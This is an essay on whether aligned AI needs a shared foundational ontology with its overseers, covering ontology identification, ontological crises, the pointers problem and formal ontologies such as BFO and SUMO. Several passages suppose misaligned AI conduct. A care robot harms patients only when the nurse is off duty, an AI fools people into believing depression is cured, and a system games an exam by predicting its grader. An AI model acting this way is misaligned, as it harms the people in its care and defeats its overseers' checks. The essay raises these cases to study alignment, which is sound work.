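# Whether aligned AI needs a shared foundational ontology with its overseers

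## What is being asked, and the argument for a shared ontology

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act as people intend and stay open to correction when they don't. People give instructions in ordinary human categories, such as when they ask a system not to injure a person, to respect a refusal, or to tell the truth about what it did. An AI system may predict the world very well without using any of these categories, which raises the question of how far people and AI systems must agree on what the world contains before anyone can rely on such instructions. One answer is that they need a single explicit set of basic categories, which the system's builders fix before it is put to use. Other researchers think that similar learned concepts, a method of translation, or just agreed tests of the system's results would be enough.

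A set of categories of this kind is usually called an ontology. People who argue about ontologies mean different things by the word, which causes some of their disagreement.

### What "ontology" means

In philosophy, ontology is a field of study, which Smith (2014) describes in *The Relevance of Philosophical Ontology to Information and Computer Science* as the science of what is. Smith traces the word to a 1606 book by the German scholastic Jacob Lorhard. Philosophers disagree about what the field involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Ontology* separates the study of what there is from the study of the most general features of what there is. It adds the questions of what a person's beliefs commit them to and what ontological questions mean. Philosophers also call a particular system of categories an ontology. "Aristotle's ontology", for example, divides the world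 into categories such as substance and quality.

Computer scientists turned this second usage into something one can build. *Formal Ontology and Information Systems* (Guarino, 1998) describes an ontology in the computing sense as an engineering artifact consisting of a vocabulary and explicit assumptions about what its words are intended to mean, usually in the form of logical axioms. In *Ontology (Definition)*, Gruber (2008) restates his much-cited formula, an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization here is the set of objects, concepts and relationships that someone presumes to exist in some area of interest. An English hospital and an Italian hospital could write ontologies with different words for the same conceptualization.

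Builders sort ontologies by generality. A domain ontology covers one subject, such as anatomy or travel. A foundational ontology, often called an upper or top-level ontology, supplies the most general categories, such as object, process and quality, which narrower vocabularies build on. Prominent examples are Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) and the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO). Pease (2026) surveys the current field in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ontology and Information Systems* and describes the border between the two levels as arbitrary. According to the entry, computer scientists care less about whether a category ultimately exists than about whether it is useful in computation.

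Writers on alignment use "ontology" more loosely, to mean the kinds of things an agent thinks in terms of, whether or not anyone has written them down. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities) asks whether an AI thinks in terms of atoms and the void, of classical physics, or of tables, chairs and people, and allows that it may have several such schemes at once. An ontology in this sense is part of the AI's world model, which is whatever it uses internally to predict its surroundings. A neural network's world model has no vocabulary. The network turns each input into a representation, a pattern of numbers, and no single number in the pattern has to stand for a person or an injury.

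In all these uses, an ontology is the kinds of things and relations that a person, program or theory uses to describe the world. A foundational ontology is a special, hand-built case of this broad sense, and it is easy to confuse the two. Pease opens with a claim few people would deny, that communicating agents need "some significant body of shared understanding" about their symbols. It takes much more argument to show that they need a single written set of top-level categories, and the case for a shared ontology sounds most persuasive when readers overlook this gap.

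### A care robot and four degrees of sharing

Suppose a nursing home buys a robot that lifts, turns and washes patients, and tells it not to harm them. The head nurse is its overseer, the person or institution that directs it, checks it and can correct it. One night a patient at risk of pressure sores refuses to be turned, and the robot turns her anyway. Her skin stays healthy, but she spends the rest of the night frightened and upset. Did the robot harm her? The nurse wants the robot to have weighed that question before it acted, and to answer it honestly and directly in the morning. How much of an ontology must she and the robot share for it to do either?

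They might share *fixed categories*. The home and the manufacturer then work from one written ontology that lists patient, refusal, injury and distress and places each under a more general category. For example, a patient is a person in a certain role, a refusal is an act, and an injury is a condition of a body. Rules connect the entries, and the robot plans and reports only in these terms.

*Common concepts* require no list. The robot has learned from examples, much as the nurses did, and something in its world model now picks out the cases they would call harm. Nobody wrote this concept down, and it may be impossible to do so. The concept includes falls, rough handling and the forced turn, but not the injection that stings for a second.

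Under *translation*, the robot may have no concept of harm. It might only track quantities such as tissue pressure, blood flow, muscle tension and the pitch of a voice. There may still be a procedure that computes from these quantities whether a nurse would say the patient was harmed. The nurse could then ask about harm while the robot keeps using its own concepts to make predictions.

Finally, with *common checks*, the two sides agree only on how to test results. The home inspects skin every morning, counts falls, reads complaints and keeps a switch that stops the robot. No one is concerned with what the robot takes the world to consist of. The weakness is that these checks can miss the forced turn, because the patient's skin passes inspection and a patient who cannot speak does not complain.

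The stronger of these degrees tend to bring the weaker ones with them. Where concepts already match, translation is trivial, and a working translation gives the home another check to run. But concepts can seem to match when they don't, because two systems can use the same word and mean different things by it. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Concept Alignment* with a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean rabbit, a stage in the life of a rabbit, or an undetached part of one, and every observation the linguist can make fits all three. A robot could likewise give the same answer as the nurse to every question she has asked so far about harm and still mean something else by the word. Rane and colleagues conclude that mutual understanding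 should rest on shared conceptual structure, not on performance in language alone. Anyone who accepts this will regard common checks as a poor substitute for common concepts, however many checks the robot passes.

### The argument

The case for the top rung comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. People express their values, and their questions about an AI's conduct, in human categories.
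2. Such statements can direct or check an AI only if something in its world model corresponds to those categories.
3. The correspondence is reliable only if both sides use the same foundational categories, fixed in advance.

Therefore an aligned AI needs a foundational ontology that it shares with its overseers.

The argument is valid if an aligned AI is defined as one that people's stated values reliably direct and that overseers can reliably check. This definition excludes a machine that behaves well by luck. By premise 1, those values and checks are expressed in human categories. By premise 2, they work only through a correspondence between those categories and the AI's world model, and they work reliably only if that correspondence is reliable. By premise 3, the correspondence is reliable only if the AI and its overseers share foundational categories. Anyone who rejects the conclusion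 therefore has to reject a premise or define alignment differently. The argument shows only that shared categories are necessary for alignment, not that they are sufficient, since a robot could have a perfect copy of the nursing home's ontology and still have no inclination to spare the patient.

Premise 1 is close to plain observation. The head nurse asks whether the robot hurt the patient, not how many kilopascals it applied. People also convey values by demonstrating a task or rating outcomes, and if those channels were enough, the premise would fail. The two sides would still need common checks, but these would require agreement only on which results people accept. However, demonstrations probably do not remove the need for categories. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what a person values depends on the concepts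 they are using, so an observer who does not realise that someone is unaware of a bike lane may conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

Premise 2 rests on the idea that an agent's goal must refer to something in its model of the world. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of an agent that is to maximise the number of paperclips, whose world model must therefore include paperclips. Alignment researchers call the task of finding what in an AI's world model corresponds to the things people care about "ontology identification". The article *Ontology identification*, on the forum LessWrong, explains that the task is hard even in principle, because a program may successfully predict an agent's sensory input even though no general rule exists for translating the program's internal representation into a statement about, say, carbon atoms.

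The premise covers both directing and checking, and it is stronger for directing. The robot needs something inside it that tracks harm if it is to avoid harm at night when nobody is watching, but the nurse can see for herself in the morning whether harm occurred. Asking the robot would require more shared ground. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that asking others what they believe works only if they are honest, have a language and share one's ontology at least in outline. If premise 2 fails altogether, only common checks are left. The essay suggests that alien concepts might matter less under methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, than under methods that read an AI's internal representations directly, though they would make debate harder too.

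The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which makes three separate claims: that the categories must be the same on both sides, that they must be the most general ones, and that someone must settle them beforehand. The closest thing to a defence of this premise in the older literature is an argument by Guarino about connecting information systems.

The argument starts with two systems that use the same language. Each has its own set of intended models, the interpretations under which the words mean what that system's builders had in mind. Real agreement requires these two sets to overlap. But an ontology is a list of axioms, and axioms nearly always admit more interpretations than their writers intended. So two ontologies can admit some of the same interpretations even when their intended models don't overlap.

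The nursing home's ontology and the manufacturer's both contain the axiom that every patient has exactly one bed and one responsible doctor. But the home uses "patient" to mean a human being, while the manufacturer's software, which grew out of a billing system, uses it to mean an admission record. Neither side sees a conflict because they share the axiom, yet the instruction not to harm patients now protects a database record instead of a person. A foundational ontology would have required someone to specify whether a patient is a physical thing or a piece of information. Guarino concludes that agreeing on a single top-level ontology seems "more convenient" than relying on the intersection of separate ones.

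He says only that a shared top-level ontology is convenient. The condition he calls necessary is that the intended models overlap, so premise 3 needs the further claim that nothing else can produce the overlap. A top-level ontology is also a list of axioms, so it will admit unintended readings too, and the gap between what people write and what they mean can recur there.

Gruber writes that an agent communicating through an ontology has to keep its statements consistent with the definitions, but need not use those terms to encode its knowledge internally. "Sharing an ontology" can therefore mean two things. If the robot only reports in the agreed vocabulary, some process has to translate its internal quantities into that written vocabulary. If the robot must also think in the vocabulary, its builders have to hold its world model to a fixed scheme while it learns. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*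 calls that "locking" an ontology and raises the question of whether it would limit the machine's ability to learn. *Ontology identification* advises against designs that assume their builders already know the true basic ontology of the universe, because physics has revised its own within the past century.

The shared ontology may also not need to be foundational. Harm is not among the top-level categories of object, process and quality, so somebody still has to define it at a lower level. The nurse and the manufacturer could agree on every top-level category and still disagree about the frightened patient. They might also settle that case without ever discussing whether a refusal is a process.

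If premise 3 is false and the other two are true, every degree below fixed categories is still available in principle. Common concepts are enough if the robot's learned notion of harm reliably matches the nurse's. If it does not, translation is enough, provided someone can find a procedure that keeps working as the robot learns. If neither is possible, then by premise 2 the home lacks the reliable direction that alignment requires, and must rely on its skin inspections and its switch. A shared ontology might still be the easiest way to get a good translation. That is an engineering claim, and it is much more defensible than premise 3.

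### Who leans which way

Builders of formal ontologies come closest to arguing that aligned AI needs a shared foundational ontology with its overseers. In APA Blog's *Commercializing Ontology* (2026), the philosopher John Beverley argues that organisations relying on AI need an "independent semantic layer" that specifies what a system is supposed to mean and what would count as an error. *Ontology for AI*, from the network of the National Center for Ontological Research, which he heads, calls ontologies a "crucial foundation" for AI systems and ties them to alignment with human values. But Beverley allows that systems with different internal technologies can work together if they preserve the same semantic commitments. On this view, systems need shared categories where they interact but don't have to use them internally.

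Rane and colleagues hold that humans and AI must align their concepts before they can align their values, but they expect this to happen through grounded learning and continual interaction, so they see no need to fix the concepts in advance. The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that many different learners in the same environment settle on roughly the same high-level concepts, and its defenders expect much of the match to come about by itself. The alignment researcher John Wentworth writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that if the hypothesis basically holds, most human concepts will translate faithfully into a strong AI's internal ontology. He gives the pessimistic alternative a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

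Those who treat alignment as translation do not expect humans and machines to have the same picture of the world. *Constituting What Counts* proposes an interface where humans decide which lasting things are in a scene and machines infer the processes those things take part in. The paper takes this division between things and processes from DOLCE, which is itself a foundational ontology.

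## How values depend on categories, and what happens when the categories change

According to Premise 3, an AI and its overseers must settle their basic categories in advance. One way to test this is to give an agent a goal written in fixed categories and ask what happens when it discovers that the world isn't made of the things those categories describe. Alignment researchers use the goal of making diamonds, which hardly anyone finds vague. Harm is a poor subject for the test because people already disagree about what it covers.

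### The diamond maximizer

The diamond maximizer is an imaginary agent whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital, measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any atom with six protons in its nucleus counts as carbon, regardless of its number of neutrons. The agent has unlimited computing power, so slow hardware can't explain a failure.

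*Ontology identification* tries to build this agent from AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating its sensory input, favours simple programs that have predicted well, and acts to maximise a reward signal. Making it maximise diamonds instead is very hard, because the programmers have no general way to find what represents carbon atoms inside such a program. If they asked for pictures of diamonds, the agent would just put pictures in front of its webcam.

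So the programmers restrict the format. Suppose they know about atoms but not nuclei. They allow only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, each with a number for its element and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon's number is 6, so a diamond atom is a 6 with a list of exactly four 6s, and the goal is a count of such atoms. This is a pure case of premise 3, since the categories are explicit, completely general, and fixed before the agent starts.

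The agent then runs experiments that classical atoms can't explain. It can't conclude that atoms have nuclei, because none of its permitted hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest explanation left is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the webcam. The agent now tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe it thinks contains this computer. It is hard to say what it would do, but it has no reason to make diamonds in our world, which it believes is simulated.

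Letting the agent believe in nuclei doesn't help if its goal is still defined in terms of basic carbon atoms. A universe made of quarks contains no basic carbon atoms, so a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, will score all such universes equally. The agent then chooses actions for their effects in universes with basic carbon, however small a probability it still gives them. In both designs, the agent stops making diamonds because the definition of carbon stays exactly as the programmers wrote it.

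A human chemist who learned about protons would decide that a carbon atom had always been an atom with six protons in its nucleus. *Ontology identification* calls this step "utility rebinding". Rebinding can involve a choice. An agent that learns about neutrons will find that carbon-14 has two more of them than ordinary carbon, and must then decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Arbital's definition includes it, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written that definition. The choice is minor for diamonds. But if people redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition will partly decide how much chimpanzees matter, which is a moral question.

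Someone who favours foundational ontologies could reply that the programmers chose bad categories, since atoms belong to a theory of physics. Top-level categories such as "object" and "process" would survive the discovery of quarks, but diamond, like harm, isn't one of them, and its definition would still have to change.

An AI would probably face this problem long before it discovered new physics, because finding a more efficient way to represent what it already knows is enough to cause it. The nursing-home robot might start with one internal quantity for distress and later replace it with several that predict patients' behaviour better. An instruction tied to the old quantity would then refer to something the robot no longer uses.

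### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "ontological crisis" for cases in which the objects someone values turn out to be missing from better models of the world. The term comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which considers an agent that starts with an ontology its programmers understand and have written a utility function for. The paper offers a procedure for translating that function into a different ontology if the agent later adopts one.

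Both ontologies must be finite-state models whose states are hidden from the agent. At every step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action, a table T gives the probabilities of moving between states. A table A gives the probability of each reading in each state. Both models have the same actions and readings because the agent's body hasn't changed.

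The next step is to find a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, together with a second map ψ in the other direction. (De Blanc writes the second map as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) A good pair of maps lets either model stand in for the other. Someone could start from a new state, translate it with φ, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back with ψ. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the predicted sensor readings should agree too. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. With subscript 0 for the old model, 1 for the new one, and x for the action, the maps should minimise

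Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The paper's printed formula has an extra matrix in each of the two terms for readings, so the matrix dimensions don't match, but de Blanc's description in words makes the intended terms clear. Finally, each new state receives the probability-weighted average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

De Blanc tries this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so the four cells have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it learns that there are five cells. De Blanc's program searched for the best maps from random starting points and settled on several different answers. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

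| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

New cell 5 corresponds to old cell 4, so it gets utility 1 and the others get 0. The agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

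This goal was easy because the agent's sensors can identify the end of the corridor. If the goal had instead been to stand in old cell 2, the new utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The agent would get about half credit for standing in the middle cell, even though nobody had said what a middle cell was worth, since the old corridor didn't have one. The corridor is also symmetrical, so a mirror-image pair of maps, with 0.503 and 0.496 swapped, would score exactly as well.

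The maps also predict movement badly around the middle. An agent that steps right from new cell 3 always arrives in new cell 4. In the old model, the agent starts in old cell 2 or old cell 3 with roughly equal probability and moves to old cell 3 or old cell 4. Translating back with de Blanc's published figures gives a 14 per cent chance of new cell 3, 36 per cent of new cell 4 and 50 per cent of new cell 5. Even without movement, mapping the middle cell to the other ontology and back returns the same cell only 28 per cent of the time. De Blanc's observation that this round trip nearly recovers the original information is fair for the ends of the corridor but not for the middle.

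The goal itself involves a larger choice. In a corridor of four cells, "stand at the right end" and "stand three steps from the left end" are the same utility function. In a corridor of five, they refer to different cells, and we can't tell from the numbers 0, 0, 0, 1 which one the programmer meant. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might stop one step short of the end. His procedure favours the end because its formula rewards maps that preserve sensor readings. That's a sensible default, but de Blanc chose what to preserve, and a different programmer might have wanted something else.

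De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. It still counts against premise 3, at least for toy worlds. The two corridor models have no common list of states, but the method links them through the agent's actions and sensor readings.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule for choosing among maps. If something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should value the second thing as they valued the first. For example, people who value warmth for its own sake should go on valuing it after they discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. If they had always counted the "heat" of chilli peppers as warmth too, they would have to decide whether both still matter. The entry acknowledges that consistency can't settle such questions, since an agent that stops caring about warmth is as consistent as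 one that transfers its concern to moving particles. The rule is a value judgement, though most people would probably accept it.

The obvious safeguard is for the AI to ask its programmers whenever it is unsure how to reinterpret a goal. This would help a great deal in practice, but *Ontology identification* points out that "programmer" is also a category, so an agent that can no longer identify carbon atoms might also be unable to identify its programmers.

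The University of Tartu thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that these are related problems that each need their own treatment. Some involve a change in the level of detail, as in the corridor. Others come from a change of context, which can affect the overseers' categories as well as the AI's. *The Specification Trap* (2025) says that "helpfulness", for example, became a different concept once AI-generated misinformation existed. It argues that retraining on new human preferences can't fix this because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, since raters who live with the misinformation can take it into account. However, a definition fixed beforehand would not reflect the change.

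### The pointers problem

The programmers in these examples knew what their goal referred to, but John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people often can't be sure what their values refer to. People mostly care about latent variables, which are unobserved quantities in a model that help explain what people observe. For example, the eyes receive light, and the brain infers a tree from it. People infer another person's happiness in the same way.

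People also care about the actual state of these things, not just their own estimate of it. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, even though they will never find out. An AI that learns only from people's estimates can therefore badly misjudge what people want. Wentworth imagines one that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds where mass graves appear in the news low, and the AI concludes that mass killings should be kept out of the news.

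A latent variable in someone's model of the world may correspond to nothing outside it, so an AI can't always serve that person's values by finding the real thing and improving it. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, so a comforting lie would not be enough. If the AI reasons with the person's model, it takes on a belief in ghosts and predicts badly. If it uses a better model, the person's values refer to something that the model doesn't contain. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means here.

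One objection to the ghost example is that nobody needs to worry about the happiness of ghosts that don't exist. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski responds with a case in which other values depend on the ghosts. Suppose a community explains honesty, hard work and the ban on killing relatives by saying that these things please the ghosts of its ancestors. When its members learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep the rules without the explanation, drop them and live for pleasure and beauty, or go through them one by one. Demski argues that they wouldn't trust their own first reaction and would need help to think it through, so an AI that predicted that reaction correctly would still not know what they wanted.

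Demski's other example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might model each problem and every link between them without a variable for depression. If it aimed to change what people believe, it could convince them that depression had been cured. It would give worse treatment if it adopted the cruder human model.

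Wentworth prefers to translate between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski worries that there may be no good translation, and he wants an AI to fail gracefully in that case instead of using the best one available. De Blanc's procedure doesn't do this, because its search for the closest map returns one even when none is good. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a stricter standard, under which a linear function counts as a translation only if it turns one ontology's descriptions exactly into the other's.

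Demski suggests that people could instead ask whether they have good reason to believe the AI's estimates track the truth about depression. Someone might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are over their own, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. The estimates have to track the truth as people conceive of it, not just match people's own estimates, because an AI could produce a match by fooling them. This requires people and the AI to agree on what counts as good evidence, but not to share a set of categories.

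### Predicting a category and pursuing it

A simpler reply to these puzzles is that the AI should work out which concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and then use the adjusted concepts. Someone can want another table even if tables don't appear in fundamental physics, and very few human concepts refer to nothing real, as the concept of a ghost does. An AI that did this could get through an ontological crisis much as a sensible person does, without anyone fixing its categories in advance. This is a good description of what people should want from an AI, but it doesn't explain how to build one that has this aim.

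A system can understand a human concept without adopting the goal that people attach to it. Suppose the care robot can predict almost perfectly which events the head nurse will call harm. It could use the predictions to avoid those events, or to make sure that they happen only when she is off duty. The robot knows the same things in both cases, but only in the first does it aim to avoid what the nurse would call harm. Training tends to produce this knowledge as a by-product, because a capable system has to predict human reactions, among other things. Correct answers to questions about what people would call harm are therefore good evidence that a system can apply the category, but much weaker evidence that it cares about it.

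Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that there was no known way to use rewards and training losses to direct a system's goals at particular things in its environment that it must infer rather than observe directly. He thinks these methods work, if at all, only for goals about the sensory data and the reward. He accepts that a system's goals might come to refer to the outside world by accident, as human goals partly do.

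In the discussion below *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considered whether it matters which concepts an AI uses internally if its answers about human categories are always right. His example was an imaginary AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by computing which marks on paper would lead a physical grader to award points, without reasoning about what the questions mean. A sceptical reader replied that such an AI could easily work out what people mean by "company" or "accept", and could therefore run a company in a way they would accept.

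Another participant answered that this works while a human is present, because the AI can predict what that person will say and the person can correct it. When the AI acts unobserved, "would a person accept this?" no longer refers to anyone's actual response. The AI has to rely on an internal stand-in for human judgement, which produced the right answers during training but may produce different ones elsewhere. Someone else suggested keeping a person present at all times, which would work for a care robot on a day shift but is harder for a system that makes thousands of decisions a minute. Research on eliciting latent knowledge addresses the related problem of how to make an AI report what it knows instead of what a human would believe.

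### How alien an AI's concepts might be

The stand-in is less worrying if the AI's concepts resemble human ones. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and that very little of what goes on inside it would translate into human thinking. Wentworth gives this view only a modest chance of being right, and considers it the main source of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. If it were right, he thinks, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the AI. Attempts to instruct the AI or read its thoughts would then fail, and efforts to make it accept correction probably would too.

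Wentworth's optimism comes from examples in physics. *The Plan* (2025), his annual account of his research, describes a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so detailed knowledge of the gas soon becomes useless. Only its energy, volume and number of particles still help with prediction. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to use these quantities, however differently their minds worked. Wentworth tries to make this idea precise for other concepts with his theory of natural latents.

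Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth in 2024 was milder than *AGI Ruin*. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap with human concepts when they concern possible actions, and much less when they are "reflective", meaning that their boundaries depend on the thinker's own make-up, as with "easy to understand". An AI to which nothing feels like effort might not have this concept, and might instead sort problems by which of its methods work on them. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) heavily reflective. If he is right, finding "electron" or "apple" inside a network is weak evidence that "harm" is there too.

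One of Wentworth's readers argued that an AI that predicts people well will probably represent their values, because those values drive much of what people do. To the AI, they are facts about its environment, like the energy of a gas. This seems right as far as prediction goes, but the same reader saw little reason to expect the AI to adopt the values it represents. A commenter on *The Plan* objected that love and humour may be natural concepts only for minds built like ours, and that how people revise their values as they learn and reflect also depends on how their minds work. An AI could therefore represent today's human values correctly and still extend them to new cases in ways that people would reject.

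*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, predicts that different systems will arrive at similar concepts when they learn from similar data under similar pressures, but that the match will be fragile. For example, image classifiers largely agree with people about photographs of apples. But someone can change the pixels of such a photograph so slightly that people barely notice, and the classifier will label it a toaster with high confidence. The essay raises the possibility that an AI's concept of goodness could likewise match the human concept in ordinary cases but differ from it once a powerful system tried to produce as much goodness as possible.

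Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even where a reasonably short translation exists, and he guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth lies there than in their dispute about concepts. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. He plans instead to understand an AI's learned concepts well enough to find a suitable goal among them, then redirect the system's planning towards it. This plan doesn't require a shared foundational ontology, but it does require the AI to have learned something close enough to the human concept.

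## Foundational ontologies: how BFO and SUMO fix shared categories

Premise 3 requires categories that are explicit, very general and settled in advance. Ontology builders have written several sets of such categories and have used them for more than twenty years to connect databases that describe the same things in different words. Their record is a useful test of the premise because it covers an easier case, in which the people involved already share a language and most of their concepts. That may not be true of a person and an AI.

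### How BFO sorts a patient, a fever and a surgery

A foundational ontology consists of classes, relations and axioms. A class is a kind of thing, and its instances are the particular things of that kind. Relations connect instances, as when a patient participates in an operation. Axioms are logical statements that limit how classes and relations can combine. Many make one class a subclass of another, so that every instance of the first is also an instance of the second. Others make two classes disjoint, so that nothing can be an instance of both.

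BFO first divides entities into continuants and occurrents, which *Grounding Realizable Entities* (2024) describes as disjoint. A continuant lasts through time without having temporal parts, while an occurrent unfolds in time and has temporal parts. A walk, for example, has a first half and a second half, but the whole person is present at every moment of the walk.

*The Common Core Ontologies* (Jensen, De Colle and colleagues, 2024) explains how continuants divide further. A baseball is an independent continuant, while its mass and shape are specifically dependent continuants because they exist only as long as that ball does. *Categories in Top-Level Ontologies* (Jansen and Smith, 2025) illustrates the difference with a tapeworm, which can move to a new host, and a headache, which can't leave the person who has it. A third group, generically dependent continuants, are things people can copy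 from one bearer to another, such as the text of a care plan.

Specifically dependent continuants include qualities, dispositions and roles. A quality, such as shape, is fully present whenever it exists. A disposition, such as the solubility of salt, can exist even if the salt never dissolves, and the salt can lose it only by changing physically. A role, such as being a student, can begin or end without any physical change in the person.

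A surgery is the easiest of the three hospital terms to classify. It is a process, and therefore an occurrent, because it has stages that follow one another. The surgeon and the patient participate in it.

In BFO, "patient" needs two entries because the human being is an object, a kind of independent continuant, while being a patient is a role she takes on when admitted. The international standard for BFO, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Top-level ontologies (TLO) — Part 2* (2021), treats terms such as "mortgagee" and "lathe operator" as defined classes, each formed by adding a restriction to a more basic kind. "Patient" can be defined the same way, as a person who has the patient role.

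A fever is harder to classify. The word can mean a raised body temperature, which is a quality of the patient, or an episode that climbs for two days and then breaks, which is a process. A single entry can't be both, because qualities are continuants and processes are occurrents. The builder has to choose one meaning or write two entries.

Builders place a domain term under a foundational class by defining it, usually in the form "an S is a G that Ds", where G is the more general class and D is what distinguishes S from the rest of G. For example, a surgery might be defined as a process that treats a patient by cutting into the body. No class is more general than the top terms, so Jansen and Smith accept that these terms have no definitions. Builders can only elucidate them with examples and necessary conditions.

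Once the terms are in place, software can check them. Three axioms are enough for a small case:

- Surgery(x) → Process(x)
- Process(x) → Occurrent(x)
- ¬(Continuant(x) ∧ Occurrent(x))

A program can infer from these that no surgery is a continuant. Suppose that one team classifies "exercise intervention" as a process and another classifies it as a material entity, which is a subclass of continuant. When someone merges the two ontologies, the program will report an error because process and material entity are disjoint, so the class can't have any instances. The error shows that the teams meant different things by the same term.

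The nursing home used "patient" to mean a human being, and the manufacturer used it to mean an admission record. BFO classifies a human being as an independent continuant and a record as a generically dependent one, so this check would have exposed the mismatch if both sides had classified the word by what they meant. The check can't detect differences within a single class. If both sides classify "harm" as a process, the program won't detect their disagreement about the frightened patient.

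### Other foundational ontologies draw the lines elsewhere

SUMO began as an attempt to merge existing high-level ontologies. *Towards a Standard Upper Ontology* (Niles and Pease, 2001) describes how the two collected ontologies without licensing restrictions, translated them into one logical language and combined them. By July 2001 SUMO had 654 terms and 2,351 assertions. Cyc was an older and much larger hand-built ontology, but its owner had released only a small part of it.

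SUMO first divides everything into the physical, which has a position in space and time, and the abstract, which covers the rest. It then divides the physical into objects and processes, and nothing can be both. This second split resembles BFO's, and Niles and Pease report that it caused "much heated debate" among their collaborators. Some held that objects extend through time just as processes do, so that a person is a very long event and there is no basic difference between the two categories. Niles and Pease kept the distinction, partly because they wanted to reuse theories that already made it. They admitted that a single, consistent and comprehensive ontology might be unattainable, and suggested that in that case it might be best to package the rival choices separately and state mappings between them where possible.

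SUMO and BFO classify the fever differently. In the 2001 version of SUMO, qualities that aren't objects in their own right are attributes, and attributes are abstract, so a raised temperature has no position in space and time. In BFO, it is a quality located in a particular patient. Both ontologies are explicit, general and fixed in advance, so a robot built on one and a hospital built on the other would each satisfy premise 3 individually, but they would fail it as a pair.

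DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, is meant to capture the categories behind human language and common sense, whether or not these match the ultimate structure of the world, while BFO is meant to describe reality itself. The two overlap a good deal, but DOLCE has some distinctions that BFO lacks. For example, it separates an amount of matter, such as some water, from an object, and it has separate classes for the qualities of physical things and the qualities of events.

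DOLCE's aim of capturing the categories of human thought may be the better one for an AI that has to understand its overseers. A nurse who asks a robot about harm is using those categories, and the robot has to answer in them even if a physicist could improve on them.

### The hub argument and who has accepted it

The main practical case for a foundational ontology is that it saves work. Connecting n vocabularies directly to one another takes up to n(n − 1)/2 mappings, while connecting each of them to one hub takes only n. Niles and Pease likewise write that builders could map the data in an existing system "just once" to a common ontology.

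| Vocabularies | Pairwise mappings | Mappings to a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |
| 600 | 179,700 | 600 |

The last row is close to BFO's situation, since *Grounding Realizable Entities* reports that over 600 open-source projects use it. Numbers like these help explain why large organisations like the idea.

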